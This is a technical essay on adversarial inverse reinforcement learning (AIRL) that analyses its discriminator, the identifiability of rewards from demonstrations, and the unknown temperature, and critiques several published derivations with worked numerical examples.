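D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) )

where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is a number that the program reads off the current policy. It has the same form as the trajectory discriminator, with the action's probability in place of the trajectory's density. One part has disappeared. The trajectory version had a trainable number for log Z, but here f must handle the normalisation itself.

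Since 1 − D is π divided by the same denominator, the odds D/(1 − D) are exp(f)/π. AIRL uses their logarithm as the policy's reward:

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

Summed over an episode, this is the reward f plus causal entropy at temperature 1, so the learner is trained to become the soft-optimal agent for f. This leaves open how the expert chose its actions.

When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. This requires exp(f) = π, so

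f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s)

Moving away from this point would lower the policy's expected reward. With this f, the expected reward in any state is E_π[log π_E − log π], which is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π_E. Its maximum is zero, reached only when the policy's action probabilities match the expert's.

For the 90/10 expert, f is −0.105 for the first action and −2.303 for the second. The policy's reward is zero for both, as GAIL's log-odds would be, but f still differs by 2.20 between them. With an entropy weight of 1, GAIL's learner ended up choosing the first action only 65% of the time. AIRL's learner reaches 90% because f contains log π_E, which exactly offsets the entropy term's pull at the expert's policy.

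### A fact about classifiers and a claim about the expert

Fu and colleagues give the result as a chain of two equalities, f = log π_E = A, where A is the advantage.

The equality f = log π_E is a fact about classifiers, and it holds for any expert who gives every action nonzero probability, provided that f is flexible enough and the learner has matched the expert. If the expert were a loaded die, f would converge to the log probabilities of its faces.

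The equality log π_E = A assumes that the expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1. The soft advantage computed from the expert's actual reward equals α log π_E only if the expert is soft-optimal at temperature α, and dropping the α requires a temperature of 1. If a soft-optimal expert at temperature 2 chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the actual reward gap between them is 4.39, but AIRL learns a gap of 2.20.

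Suppose the expert always intends to take the better action but slips one time in ten, however much is at stake, so it is not soft-optimal. Its choices are again 90/10, and f is again −0.105 for the better action and −2.303 for the other. The demonstrations would be identical whether the better action was worth a penny more than the other or a million pounds more, so f cannot reflect the difference.

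The chain of reasoning is valid within Fu and colleagues' framework, which defines the expert as soft-optimal. They checked it in randomly generated decision processes with 16 states and four actions, where an unrestricted f recovered a shaped version of the advantage. But they computed the policies by soft value iteration, which produces soft-optimal agents. The test therefore confirms the algebra when the assumption holds, but is little evidence about experts who choose actions some other way.

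Even when f is the true soft advantage, it depends on the environment in which the expert acted. Fu and colleagues therefore prefer a state-only reward for training a policy in a changed environment.

### The learned function before training ends

The result f = log π_E applies only when the learner and expert visit states equally often. Let d(s) be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends in state s. AIRL's f is the discriminator's log-odds plus log π, the same sum that revealed GAIL's implicit cost, so with the best discriminator

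f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

The extra term appears because the program can compute the probability of the learner's action but not how often the learner reaches the state. The discriminator's formula therefore includes only the action probability, and f has to account for the difference in state frequencies. In the trajectory version, the policy's density covers the whole route to each state, so the ideal cost doesn't depend on the learner. AIRL gives up that independence to make training easier.

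For an example, imagine an expert who begins each episode by entering room A with probability 0.9 or room B with probability 0.1. Whoever enters a room stays there, with nothing to decide, until the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the learner currently enters room A 80% of the time. With the best discriminator, f has these values:

| Situation | f while the learner enters A 80% of the time | f after the learner matches the expert |
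|---|---|---|
| At the start, entering A | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| At the start, entering B | −2.303 | −2.303 |
| Waiting in A | 0.118 | 0 |
| Waiting in B | −0.693 | 0 |

In the starting state, f contains the expert's exact log-probabilities even before the learner has matched them, because both agents always pass through that state. In any state, the extra term in f is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect how the actions compare.

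It does affect how attractive the state is. Waiting in room A now adds 0.118 per step, because the expert spends more time there than the learner does. Waiting in B subtracts 0.693 per step. Over the rest of the episode these add up to 1.06 and −6.24, which together outweigh the expert's actual log-odds of 2.20 at the door. The penalty for B only measures how much more the learner waits there than the expert does. If we stopped training here and took f for the expert's reward, we would wrongly conclude that the expert strongly dislikes sitting in room B.

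The term is useful for imitation because it penalises a learner for being in states the expert rarely visits, whatever the learner does next. Behavioural cloning does not correct for this kind of drift.

### Does the discriminator follow the likelihood gradient?

The fixed point doesn't determine what AIRL optimises during training. Fu and colleagues argue in their appendix that AIRL solves the maximum causal entropy problem. They differentiate the discriminator's objective and obtain the expert's average of ∂f minus a weighted average of ∂f over a mixture of expert and learner samples. The likelihood gradient has the same form when estimated by importance sampling. They conclude that the two gradients match, with f as the reward, when the policy is already optimal for f.

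That condition is not enough. Take the 90/10 expert and a single feature equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so that f is θ and 0 respectively. Earlier, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovered θ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 from this feature. Suppose AIRL starts from this θ and the policy that is optimal for it. The learner then has the expert's 90/10 split, so the likelihood gradient is zero.

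The discriminator's gradient is not zero. D is 9/(9 + 0.9) = 0.91 for the first action and 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91 for the second, so the discriminator assigns every sample a 91% probability of coming from the expert, although half come from the learner. Lowering θ reduces the classification loss, and θ keeps falling until exp(θ) = 0.9, or θ = −0.105. The optimal policy for that θ chooses the first action only 47% of the time. AIRL settled on a different reward and a much worse policy even though the expert was exactly soft-optimal for a reward in the family.

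The cause is that f has no term for log Z. If we add a trainable constant to f, AIRL finds θ = 2.20 and a constant of −2.30, which give the usual values of −0.105 and −2.303. A problem with many states needs a separate constant for each state. A neural network that takes the state and action as input can represent these constants, so the difficulty need not arise in Fu and colleagues' imitation benchmarks. But f must still account for log Z as well as the reward.

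Arenz and Neumann, and Ni and colleagues, criticise the gradient argument for a related reason. The importance weights in the discriminator's gradient are correct only if exp(f) matches the expert's action probabilities, since the expert supplies half the samples. They therefore conclude that the gradients coincide only once the learner has matched the expert and the discriminator is optimal, at which point both gradients are zero.

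I would put the condition slightly differently. Whenever f equals log π, the discriminator outputs 1/2 and its gradient is

½( E_{ρ_E}[∂f] − E_{ρ_π}[∂f] )

where the averages are over the expert's and learner's state-action frequencies. The learner is soft-optimal for f = log π, because that reward makes V_soft zero in every state. So this is half the causal likelihood gradient, even if the learner is still far from the expert. For a learner who chooses at random, with f = log 0.5 for both actions, the discriminator's gradient for the first action is 0.2 and the likelihood's is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

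The critics are right that this does not justify the whole training process. Once the discriminator changes f, f generally no longer equals the logarithm of any policy, and optimising the policy does not restore the equality. The first update moves in the direction of increasing likelihood, but we have no guarantee that later ones do.

### Reverse divergence

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give AIRL a different objective, without a likelihood. They start from a family of divergences between the expert's and learner's state-action frequencies,

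Σ ρ_π(s,a) φ( ρ_E(s,a) / ρ_π(s,a) )

with ρ_E and ρ_π scaled to sum to one. Each convex function φ gives a different measure of mismatch. (The usual name for φ is f, which AIRL already uses for its network.) Their algorithm, f-MAX, trains a critic to estimate the chosen divergence and then trains the policy to reduce it.

For φ(u) = −log u, the divergence is KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence, from the expert to the model. With a perfect critic, f-MAX gives the policy the reward log ρ_E − log ρ_π − 1. AIRL's reward is the discriminator's log-odds, which equal log ρ_E − log ρ_π when the discriminator is perfect. These rewards differ by a constant, so Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that AIRL minimises the reverse divergence.

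Ni and colleagues deny this. They object that the argument uses an ordinary discriminator, whereas AIRL's contains the policy. If AIRL's discriminator were perfect, they argue, f would have to depend on the current policy and could no longer serve as a fixed reward. (Their formula for it leaves out a logarithm, but the dependence is real: it is the state-frequency term above.)

I think this objection disproves less than Ni and colleagues claim. An ordinary discriminator with log-odds ℓ and AIRL's with f = ℓ + log π make the same predictions. So if f can be any function of state and action, the best discriminator of either kind has the same log-odds, and the policy receives the same reward. Their result shows that f is not yet a stable reward during training. That is a good reason not to interpret f early, but it doesn't establish which divergence the policy is reducing.

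Arenz and Neumann raise a stronger objection. An adversarial method keeps the discriminator fixed during the policy's update, but AIRL's reward, f − log π, contains the policy itself, so part of it changes as the policy does. They know of no adversarial formulation with this objective.

The difference matters if the policy takes a large step. Against a learner that chooses uniformly at random, the log-odds for the 90/10 expert are 0.59 and −1.61. If we keep these fixed, the best response is to take the first action every time. If the log π term changes with the policy, the best response is 90/10, and the learner matches the expert in one update. For a very small update the two procedures agree, because the expected gradient of log π under π is zero. So Ghasemipour and colleagues' description is accurate when policy steps are small and the discriminator is nearly perfect.

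Experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues help explain why these methods imitate well, though they cannot settle the matter. They built a variant called FAIRL that changes the policy's reward to minimise the forward divergence. On the Ant task with four demonstrations, behavioural cloning averaged a return of 82, their version of AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. The pattern was similar on three other tasks and with more demonstrations, and they report that either adversarial method can outperform the other with enough tuning. The advantage over cloning therefore seems to come from matching the states the expert visits, not from the direction of the divergence.

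When the learner can match the expert exactly, every divergence in the family has the same minimum, so we cannot tell from good scores which one AIRL is minimising. These experts also suited the maximum-entropy model unusually well. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained them with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy, and recorded actions sampled from their policies instead of their most likely actions. The demonstrations should therefore be approximately soft-optimal for the true reward divided by the training temperature. But the comparison scored only the policies and did not use this chance to check the learned function against a known advantage.

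### A derivation without an adversary

Arenz and Neumann propose that AIRL is not really an adversarial method. They also want to minimise the reverse divergence, but they avoid a reward that changes with the policy. Call the policy that produced the discriminator's training samples π̃. They replace the learner's current frequencies with those of π̃, and add a penalty for moving away from it. The policy then maximises

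J(π) = E_{ρ_π}[ log( ρ_E / ρ_π̃ ) + log π̃ − log π ]

The first two terms inside the brackets are the f that the best AIRL discriminator learns. So J is AIRL's policy objective, including the entropy bonus, and this part of the argument is correct.

They then claim that J is a lower bound on −KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), with equality at π = π̃. If so, any policy that improves J must also reduce the divergence, however large the update. AIRL would then have a stronger convergence guarantee than adversarial methods, which need small policy updates.

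The bound goes the wrong way. Writing each frequency as d(s)π(a|s) and subtracting gives

J(π) − ( −KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) ) = KL( d_π ‖ d_π̃ )

The right-hand side can't be negative, so J lies above the quantity it is supposed to bound from below. The mistake is in the penalty, which should be the divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories. That divergence adds up over an episode, which lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, but the next line of the derivation replaces the total with an average per step. With γ = 0.9, this makes the penalty ten times too small.

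In the two-room example, when the learner enters room A 80% of the time, the reverse divergence is 0.044 and J is −0.044. If the policy is then fully optimised for the f in the table, the log-odds of entering A are 2.20 from the decision itself plus 7.30 from the difference between the rooms, so the learner enters A more than 99.99% of the time. J rises to 0.095, even though the divergence more than doubles, to 0.105. J therefore cannot be a lower bound on the negated divergence, which is now −0.105.

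The learner now almost never visits room B, so in the next round the discriminator's f gives waiting there a very high reward. The fully optimised policy then enters B practically every time, and the divergence rises to 2.30. Each full round multiplies the error in the learner's log-odds by −9, so training swings from one room to the other even with a perfect discriminator and no noise.

Small updates prevent this. Moving the log-odds a tenth of the way towards the policy that is optimal for f takes the learner from 80% to exactly 90% in one update. The stronger penalty that the derivation should have contained has the same effect. AIRL therefore needs limited policy steps, as GAIL does, and Fu and colleagues limited them by using TRPO. How much this matters depends on the task. If early choices don't affect which states come later, as in the repeated 90/10 choice, a full update matches the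 expert's policy.

Arenz and Neumann tested a related algorithm that learns from recordings without interacting with the environment. On Half-Cheetah it used 10,000 policy updates per round, while the adversarial method they compared it with used one. It seemed to do better, although they warn against reading much into the comparison. Both learners started from a behavioural clone of the expert. From a random start, the new algorithm did not learn at all, which Arenz and Neumann attribute to the learner's and expert's samples barely overlapping. The experiment shows that very large updates can work when the learner starts close to the expert, but it doesn't support a guarantee that they work from every starting point.

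### What remains of the link to maximum entropy

Despite these earlier problems, AIRL ends at a solution of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning if the learner matches the expert and f can be any function of state and action. No policy predicts the expert's choices better on average than π_E itself, and the soft-optimal policy for f = log π_E is π_E, so this f attains the highest possible likelihood. This also holds in random environments if we use the causal likelihood instead of the transition-weighted formula in Fu and colleagues' paper.

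If either requirement fails, the two methods can learn different rewards. When the policy cannot reproduce the expert, the two visit states at different frequencies, and f includes a term for that difference. A maximum-likelihood reward is fitted against its own soft-optimal policy and has no such term.

Reaching the maximum likelihood also doesn't confirm that the expert is soft-optimal. With an unrestricted f, the expert who slips one time in ten yields f = log π_E and the highest possible likelihood, just as a soft-optimal expert does. As with GAIL's implicit cost, f then adds no information beyond the logarithm of the learned policy. A restricted f, such as a reward on states plus a shaping term, can add information because only some policies are soft-optimal for a reward of that form.

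## Can demonstrations show that an expert is not soft-optimal?

Demonstrations from one environment cannot refute the maximum-entropy model if the reward may be any function of state and action, because every expert who gives each action some probability is exactly soft-optimal for some such reward. The model becomes testable only when the reward is restricted, for example to depend on the state alone or to also explain the expert's behaviour in a second environment. AIRL relies on a restriction of this kind for its main claim, that it can learn a reward which still works after the environment changes.

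### A reward for every policy

Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and set r(s,a) = α log π(a|s). Suppose that V_soft is zero in every state. Then Q_soft equals r, and the soft Bellman equation gives

V_soft(s) = α log Σ_a exp( log π(a|s) ) = α log 1 = 0

as supposed. For γ below 1 the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so this must be it. The soft-optimal policy exp((Q_soft − V_soft)/α) is therefore π itself.

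The argument also works for a much larger family of rewards. Choose any function V of the state and let

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

If V is the soft value, then Q_soft = r + γE[V(s′)] = α log π(a|s) + V(s). Because the probabilities sum to one, putting this into the equation for V_soft returns V(s), and the soft-optimal policy is again π. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this result and its converse, that every reward for which π is soft-optimal has this form. They explain the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) free numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one, and the remaining n are the values of V.

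A person who plans to watch one episode and always watches three is soft-optimal for a reward that favours three episodes. An action that the expert never takes would need an infinitely negative reward, but no finite set of demonstrations can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. But an expert who strictly alternates between two actions does contradict the model, unless the state includes the previous action.

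Other models of the expert can also fit any such policy. The Boltzmann-rational model does so if we set Q = α log π and work backwards to the reward. So does a perverse model whose agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(−Q/α) and therefore prefers the worse ones. For the 90/10 expert's single decision, the soft-optimal model gives a reward gap of 2.20 and the perverse model gives −2.20. Both models fit the recordings perfectly, so the choice of model only determines how we translate behaviour into reward.

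Skalse and Abate recount a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner will always face degenerate solutions if it learns the reward and the model of the expert together by preferring the simplest joint explanation.

### Liking the door or liking the room

The free function V matters because it determines whether the expert likes an action for itself or for where it leads. The expert in the earlier example enters room A 90% of the time and room B 10% of the time, then stays there with nothing to decide. The left door leads to A and the right door to B, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. If V is zero everywhere, the expert likes the left door 2.20 more than the right one and has no preference between the rooms. This reward is AIRL's unrestricted f = log π_E. Another choice of V makes the doors equally good and gives room A 0.244 more reward per step than room B. The discounted difference over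 the rest of the episode is 0.244 × 9 = 2.20, so this reward produces the same behaviour.

Suppose a builder swaps the rooms. An agent trained on the first reward still goes left 90% of the time and ends up in room B, while an agent trained on the second reward goes right 90% of the time and ends up in room A.

Cao and colleagues call an expert with a constant V myopic, because it can ignore the future when choosing actions. They suggest that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such an expert. This is fair for the unrestricted f, but the trajectory formula exp(reward)/Z doesn't require a constant V. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel along a trajectory for any V.

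### Watching the same expert elsewhere

We can also find out which reward is right by swapping the rooms. Suppose the expert goes left 90% of the time before the swap and 50% of the time after it. Let x be the expert's preference for the left door itself, and y the discounted value of being in room A rather than room B. The log-odds of going left are x + y = ln 9 before the swap and x − y = 0 after it, so x and y are both 1.10.

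If both doors open onto either room with equal probability, y no longer affects the choice, so the log-odds of going left are 1.10 and the expert should go left 75% of the time. If the expert goes left at a different rate, no fixed reward makes it soft-optimal at temperature 1 in all three buildings.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that two agents are soft-optimal for the same reward, with the same known temperature but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the two settings differ enough, either exactly one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant, or none does. If none does, at least one of the assumptions is false. The settings differ enough when adding constants is the only way to change both agents' values and leave their inferred rewards equal. This condition gives one equation for each state and action, but only two unknown values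 per state.

Changing only the discount factor can distinguish between the two explanations of the expert's choice of door. At γ = 0.5, future steps in a room have a total weight of 1 instead of 9. An expert who cares only about the rooms would then choose the left door 56% of the time, while one who cares only about the door would still choose the left door 90% of the time. Experimenters can't easily set a person's discount factor, but they can change the chance that the task ends after each step, which has the same effect in this model.

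A deadline can serve the same purpose. If the expert's task ends after a known number of steps and its reward doesn't change over time, its policy changes as the end approaches. Without discounting, each additional step available in the rooms should shift the log-odds at the doors by the same amount. Cao and colleagues extend work by Kim and colleagues from deterministic to random environments, and give conditions under which these changes identify the reward. The final reward must be known, every state must be reachable at a common time, and the action sequences must produce enough different patterns of visits.

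These results assume that we know the expert's policy exactly. When the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are ill-conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. More demonstrations from a single environment don't remove the ambiguity in the reward. In 2025, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* used least squares to select one representative reward by convention, and bounded the error in estimating it from finite data. With more data, the estimate approaches this representative, which may still differ from the expert's own reward.

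Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well, which makes the reward more ambiguous in a random environment. In the earlier coin-toss gamble, for example, only a coin with different odds could separate the reward for winning from the reward for losing.

### Limiting the reward

Demonstrations from a single environment can show that an expert is not soft-optimal if we assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. A soft-optimal expert can then prefer one action to another only because of where they lead, so it must choose actions with the same consequences with equal probability. The 90/10 expert, who faces the same choice in the same state forever, violates this condition because both actions lead back to that state.

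Cao and colleagues turn this into an exact test. A reward on states can explain a policy if and only if some function V satisfies

α( log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) ) = γ( E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a₀] )

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed action used for comparison. The equations usually outnumber the unknown values of V, so most policies fail.

Suppose a third room, C, joins A and B, and an expert chooses between two rooms at each of three junctions. The expert picks A over B nine times in ten, and B over C nine times in ten. For a soft-optimal expert the log-odds add, so the odds of picking A over C must be 81 to 1. An expert who slips one time in ten, regardless of the rewards, picks A over C with odds of only 9 to 1. In 50 visits to the junction between A and C, this expert would enter C five times on average, compared with less than once for a soft-optimal expert. Restricting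 the reward to a fixed set of features constrains the odds in a similar way. If the reward is linear in distance and depends on nothing else, an expert who takes a route one mile shorter with odds of 9 to 1 must take a route two miles shorter with odds of 81 to 1.

We can't tell from a failed test which assumption was wrong. The expert may not be soft-optimal, or may be soft-optimal for a reward that includes a preference for one of the doors at the last junction. To conclude that the model of the expert is wrong, we need independent reasons to trust the restriction on the reward. The restriction is strictest when the reward is known in advance, as it is to researchers in simulated tasks. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human demonstrations differ observably from data generated with the standard models.

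The discriminator in a restricted AIRL may not reveal the failure. For the repeated 90/10 choice, a reward on states gives f the same value for both actions, so the learner chooses between them at random and the discriminator settles at 1/2 for both. This looks like successful training, even though the learner and expert differ. A separate, unrestricted classifier would still distinguish them.

### AIRL with a reward on states

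To learn a reward that survives a change of environment, Fu and colleagues split AIRL's network into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward, and h is a shaping term. The discriminator now also takes the next state s′ as input, but is otherwise unchanged. After training, the user discards h and trains a new policy on g.

They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant, under certain conditions. At the end of successful training, f = log π_E, which for a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1 is the advantage. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the soft value. Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

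g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ( V(s′) − h(s′) )

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so V − h must have the same value at every state the expert could move to from s. If these sets of next states overlap enough to connect all the states, V − h equals a constant k everywhere. Then h = V − k and g = r − (1 − γ)k, so both networks are correct up to a constant.

In the two-room example, the formula forces g to be 0.244 higher in room A than in room B. This is the second of the two earlier explanations, the one that still works after the builder swaps the rooms.

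### What each condition does

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Fu and colleagues require every state to be linked to every other. In the example, A and B are linked because both can follow the starting state. But no state leads back to the starting state, so it isn't linked to A or B, and its reward remains unknown. This matters only if the environment changes to let the agent wait outside the doors.

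A cyclic environment can also fail the condition. Suppose the expert always alternates between two groups of states. Adding 1 to the reward in every state of the first group and subtracting 1/γ in every state of the second changes nothing, since 1 − γ·(1/γ) = 0. Fu and colleagues suggest that the condition holds if, for example, the agent can stay in any state and can eventually reach any state from any other.

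In a random environment, linked states aren't enough. Cao and colleagues imagine an agent whose only action can lead to any state. Every state is linked to every other, but the agent behaves the same way under every reward, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. Fu and colleagues' proof requires all possible next states to have the same potential, but in a random environment the equations constrain only averages over next states. Cao and colleagues show that linking is necessary and sufficient if the environment is deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

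That result concerns what an ideal observer could infer. AIRL has another difficulty in random environments because f includes the term γh(s′), which depends on the next state that actually occurred. The expert's action probabilities don't depend on that outcome, so f generally cannot equal log π_E.

Suppose each door opens onto the wrong room one time in ten, and a soft-optimal expert still chooses the left door 90% of the time. The true reward gap between the rooms is then 0.31 per step. Training AIRL's discriminator and policy fully against each other gives a gap of 0.27, and the learner chooses the left door 87% of the time. The recovered reward is therefore biased when transitions are random, though it is still useful in this case.

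If the true reward depends on the action, g cannot represent it. An expert who likes choosing the left door would appear to like whatever lies behind it. Fu and colleagues also prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. This supports restricting g to states, but doesn't show that a particular expert's reward depends only on the state.

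The last condition is that the expert is soft-optimal. When this condition fails, g may still fit the demonstrations perfectly. With only rooms A and B, AIRL learns a reward gap of 0.244 from the expert who slips one time in ten, however strongly that expert actually prefers one room to the other. The third room would reveal the misfit, but someone who recorded only the first junction would not see it.

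### Did the demonstrators satisfy the model?

Fu and colleagues first tested the theorem on the small random decision processes with 16 states and four actions. The true reward depended only on the state, and was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. When AIRL was restricted to rewards that depend only on the state, it recovered the true reward up to a constant. Under new transition probabilities, the policy trained on this recovered reward was optimal, while the policy trained on a state-action reward did only slightly better than random.

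These demonstrators were constructed to be soft-optimal, so the test provides no evidence about other kinds of expert. If the randomly drawn transition matrices were stochastic, as the description suggests, the test did go beyond the theorem for deterministic dynamics.

The two larger tests used simulated bodies. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by passing a wall on the left during training, and on the right during testing. In the other, a four-legged ant learned to run forward, after which Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its front legs. Average scores over five runs were:

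| Method | Reward on states only | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | No | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | Yes | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | No | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | Yes | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Policy from GAIL, reused | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Only AIRL with a state-only reward transferred. In the maze, it did almost as well as training on the true reward. The ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, but scored less than half as much as it did when trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the unrestricted reward mostly learned to repeat the expert's movements, such as taking a path that was now blocked.

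It's unclear whether these demonstrators were soft-optimal. Fu and colleagues trained them with TRPO on the true reward. They list an entropy weight of 1.0 for the maze and 0.1 for the ant "across all methods", but don't state whether they used these weights to train the demonstrators. Even if they did, a policy restricted to bell-shaped action distributions may not be able to match the soft-optimal one.

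The scores can't show whether the expert was soft-optimal either. In the maze, many rewards that are highest at the goal would lead a new agent there, even if their scale is wrong. Good transfer therefore shows that g captured roughly where the expert wanted to go, but not that the expert traded reward against randomness as the model assumes.

Other training details may have helped. Fu and colleagues limited g further by making it linear in these tasks. They also found that a reward learned late in training tends to fit only the learner's latest behaviour, so they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

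### Two reanalyses of transfer

Later researchers often had less success with AIRL's rewards, even after replacing TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which usually needs less practice data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the failures to SAC's entropy bonus. They prove that if AIRL uses SAC and recovers a reward on states, that reward contains an extra term,

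γα E[ log π*(a′|s′) ]

where π* is the expert's policy. The expected log-probability of the next action depends on the environment's dynamics, so the reward should transfer badly. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that doesn't require an entropy bonus, and then using SAC to train the new policy.

The extra term appears because the proof describes the expert with the ordinary Bellman equation and the learned reward with the soft one. If the expert is soft-optimal at the same temperature, as AIRL assumes, both equations contain the entropy term and it cancels. If the expert is optimal in the ordinary sense and each state has a single best action, log π* is zero for the action taken, so the term also disappears. Switching to PPO doesn't remove entropy from AIRL, because the reward f − log π already includes it.

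An additional entropy bonus from SAC can still do harm in a different way, by making the learner more random than the expert. With an extra entropy weight of 0.1, a learner imitating an expert that chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time would choose it 88% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also replace the linked-states condition with one based on a matrix P of the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy. They claim that AIRL recovers the reward as γ approaches 1 if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In their counterexample to the older condition, the middle one of three states leads to all three with equal probability, and the other two lead only to themselves. All three are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of the required 2.

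Averaging over the expert's actions discards information needed to identify the reward. If the middle state has three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, the environment is deterministic and linked, so the reward is identifiable despite the rank of 1. Conversely, if there are two states and a single action that leads to either with probability 1/2, P − I has the required rank, but the agent would behave the same way under any reward. The rank condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. The error in the proof is that it sets the difference between the learned and true rewards to zero when solving for the shaping, although the proof is supposed to determine that difference.

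*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) examines how often the rank condition holds in large environments. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou draw each row of P uniformly at random from all distributions over next states. They prove that, with high probability, P − I has one singular value of zero, while the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the proof. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm's training variance, not from AIRL's framework.

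The result about random matrices doesn't support this conclusion, because whether demonstrations reveal the reward depends on how much the actions differ in their effects, which the rank condition doesn't measure. In an environment drawn this way, every action spreads the probability of the next state across all the states, so the choice of action matters less as the environment grows. With 2,500 states and values that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds between two actions typically have a magnitude of only about 0.03. A reward would be harder to recover from such behaviour, even though the rank condition holds. These random environments also differ from those of real robots, which move mostly to nearby states.

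The experiments are more informative than the theorems. Both papers use five transfers, three between mazes and two from the normal ant to one with disabled or lengthened legs. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best over five runs, and performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results were similar for rewards saved at several points late in training. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

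This suggests that Fu and colleagues' success was not limited to their two tasks, and that the training algorithm matters a great deal. But PPO and SAC differ both in their use of entropy and in whether they reuse old data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. An algorithm that reuses data without an entropy bonus could have separated the two explanations, but the first paper reports that the gradients of one such algorithm, TD3, vanished during imitation.

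## What does the temperature do to a recovered reward?

The results so far on recovering a reward assume that the expert's temperature is known. In practice it is unknown, and it can't be inferred from recordings of a soft-optimal expert, because the expert's behaviour depends only on the reward divided by the temperature. AIRL's derivation sets the temperature to 1 without comment. For some purposes this is just a choice of units, but for others it changes the behaviour that the recovered reward leads to.

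### One equation with two unknowns

Dividing the soft Bellman equations by α gives

Q_soft(s,a)/α = r(s,a)/α + γ E[ V_soft(s′)/α ]

V_soft(s)/α = log Σ_a exp( Q_soft(s,a)/α )

The expert's action probabilities depend on the reward and the temperature only through the ratio r/α, so doubling both leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the expert chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%, the reward gap between them is α ln 9, which is 2.20 at α = 1, 0.22 at α = 0.1 and 22 at α = 10. All three combinations of reward gap and temperature give the recordings the same likelihood, so more recordings can't distinguish between them.

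We can't find the temperature by watching the expert in a second environment. Earlier, we swapped the rooms behind the two doors to work out how much of the expert's preference was for the left door (x) and how much was for room A (y), but we assumed a temperature of 1. With α unknown, the equations are x + y = α ln 9 and x − y = 0, so x and y are both 1.10α. The expert cares equally about the door and the room, but we can't say how much without knowing α.

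If we know the reward instead, the same equation gives the temperature. Suppose the first action in a game earns one point more than the second, and the player cares only about points. A player who chooses the first action 90% of the time has α = 1/ln 9 = 0.455, or a rationality parameter β = 1/α of 2.20. A player who chooses it 99% of the time has β = 4.60. So when the reward already has units, such as points or money, setting α = 1 assumes a particular degree of rationality.

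### How economists handle the same problem

Econometricians use this formula to model how people choose between options such as a bus and a car. In a discrete-choice model, each option has a utility u_a that the analyst models, plus a random taste shock that only the person choosing can see. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, then to the analyst, the probability that the person picks option a is proportional to exp(u_a/σ), so σ plays the role of α.

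The data can't determine σ, so economists usually set it to 1 and state that they have done so. The estimated coefficients then measure utility relative to the spread of the shocks, and economists often report their ratios, which don't depend on σ. Suppose a commuter's fitted utility falls by 0.1 per minute of travel and by 0.5 per pound of fare. With σ = 2 the coefficients would be 0.2 and 1, but a minute would still be worth 20 pence. The temperature in money is £2 in this example, so a fare difference of £4.39 produces a 90/10 split.

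The documentation for the software package econirl places AIRL in this setting. The agent has independent logit taste shocks, and its value function satisfies the soft Bellman equation with no scale parameter, which amounts to σ = 1.

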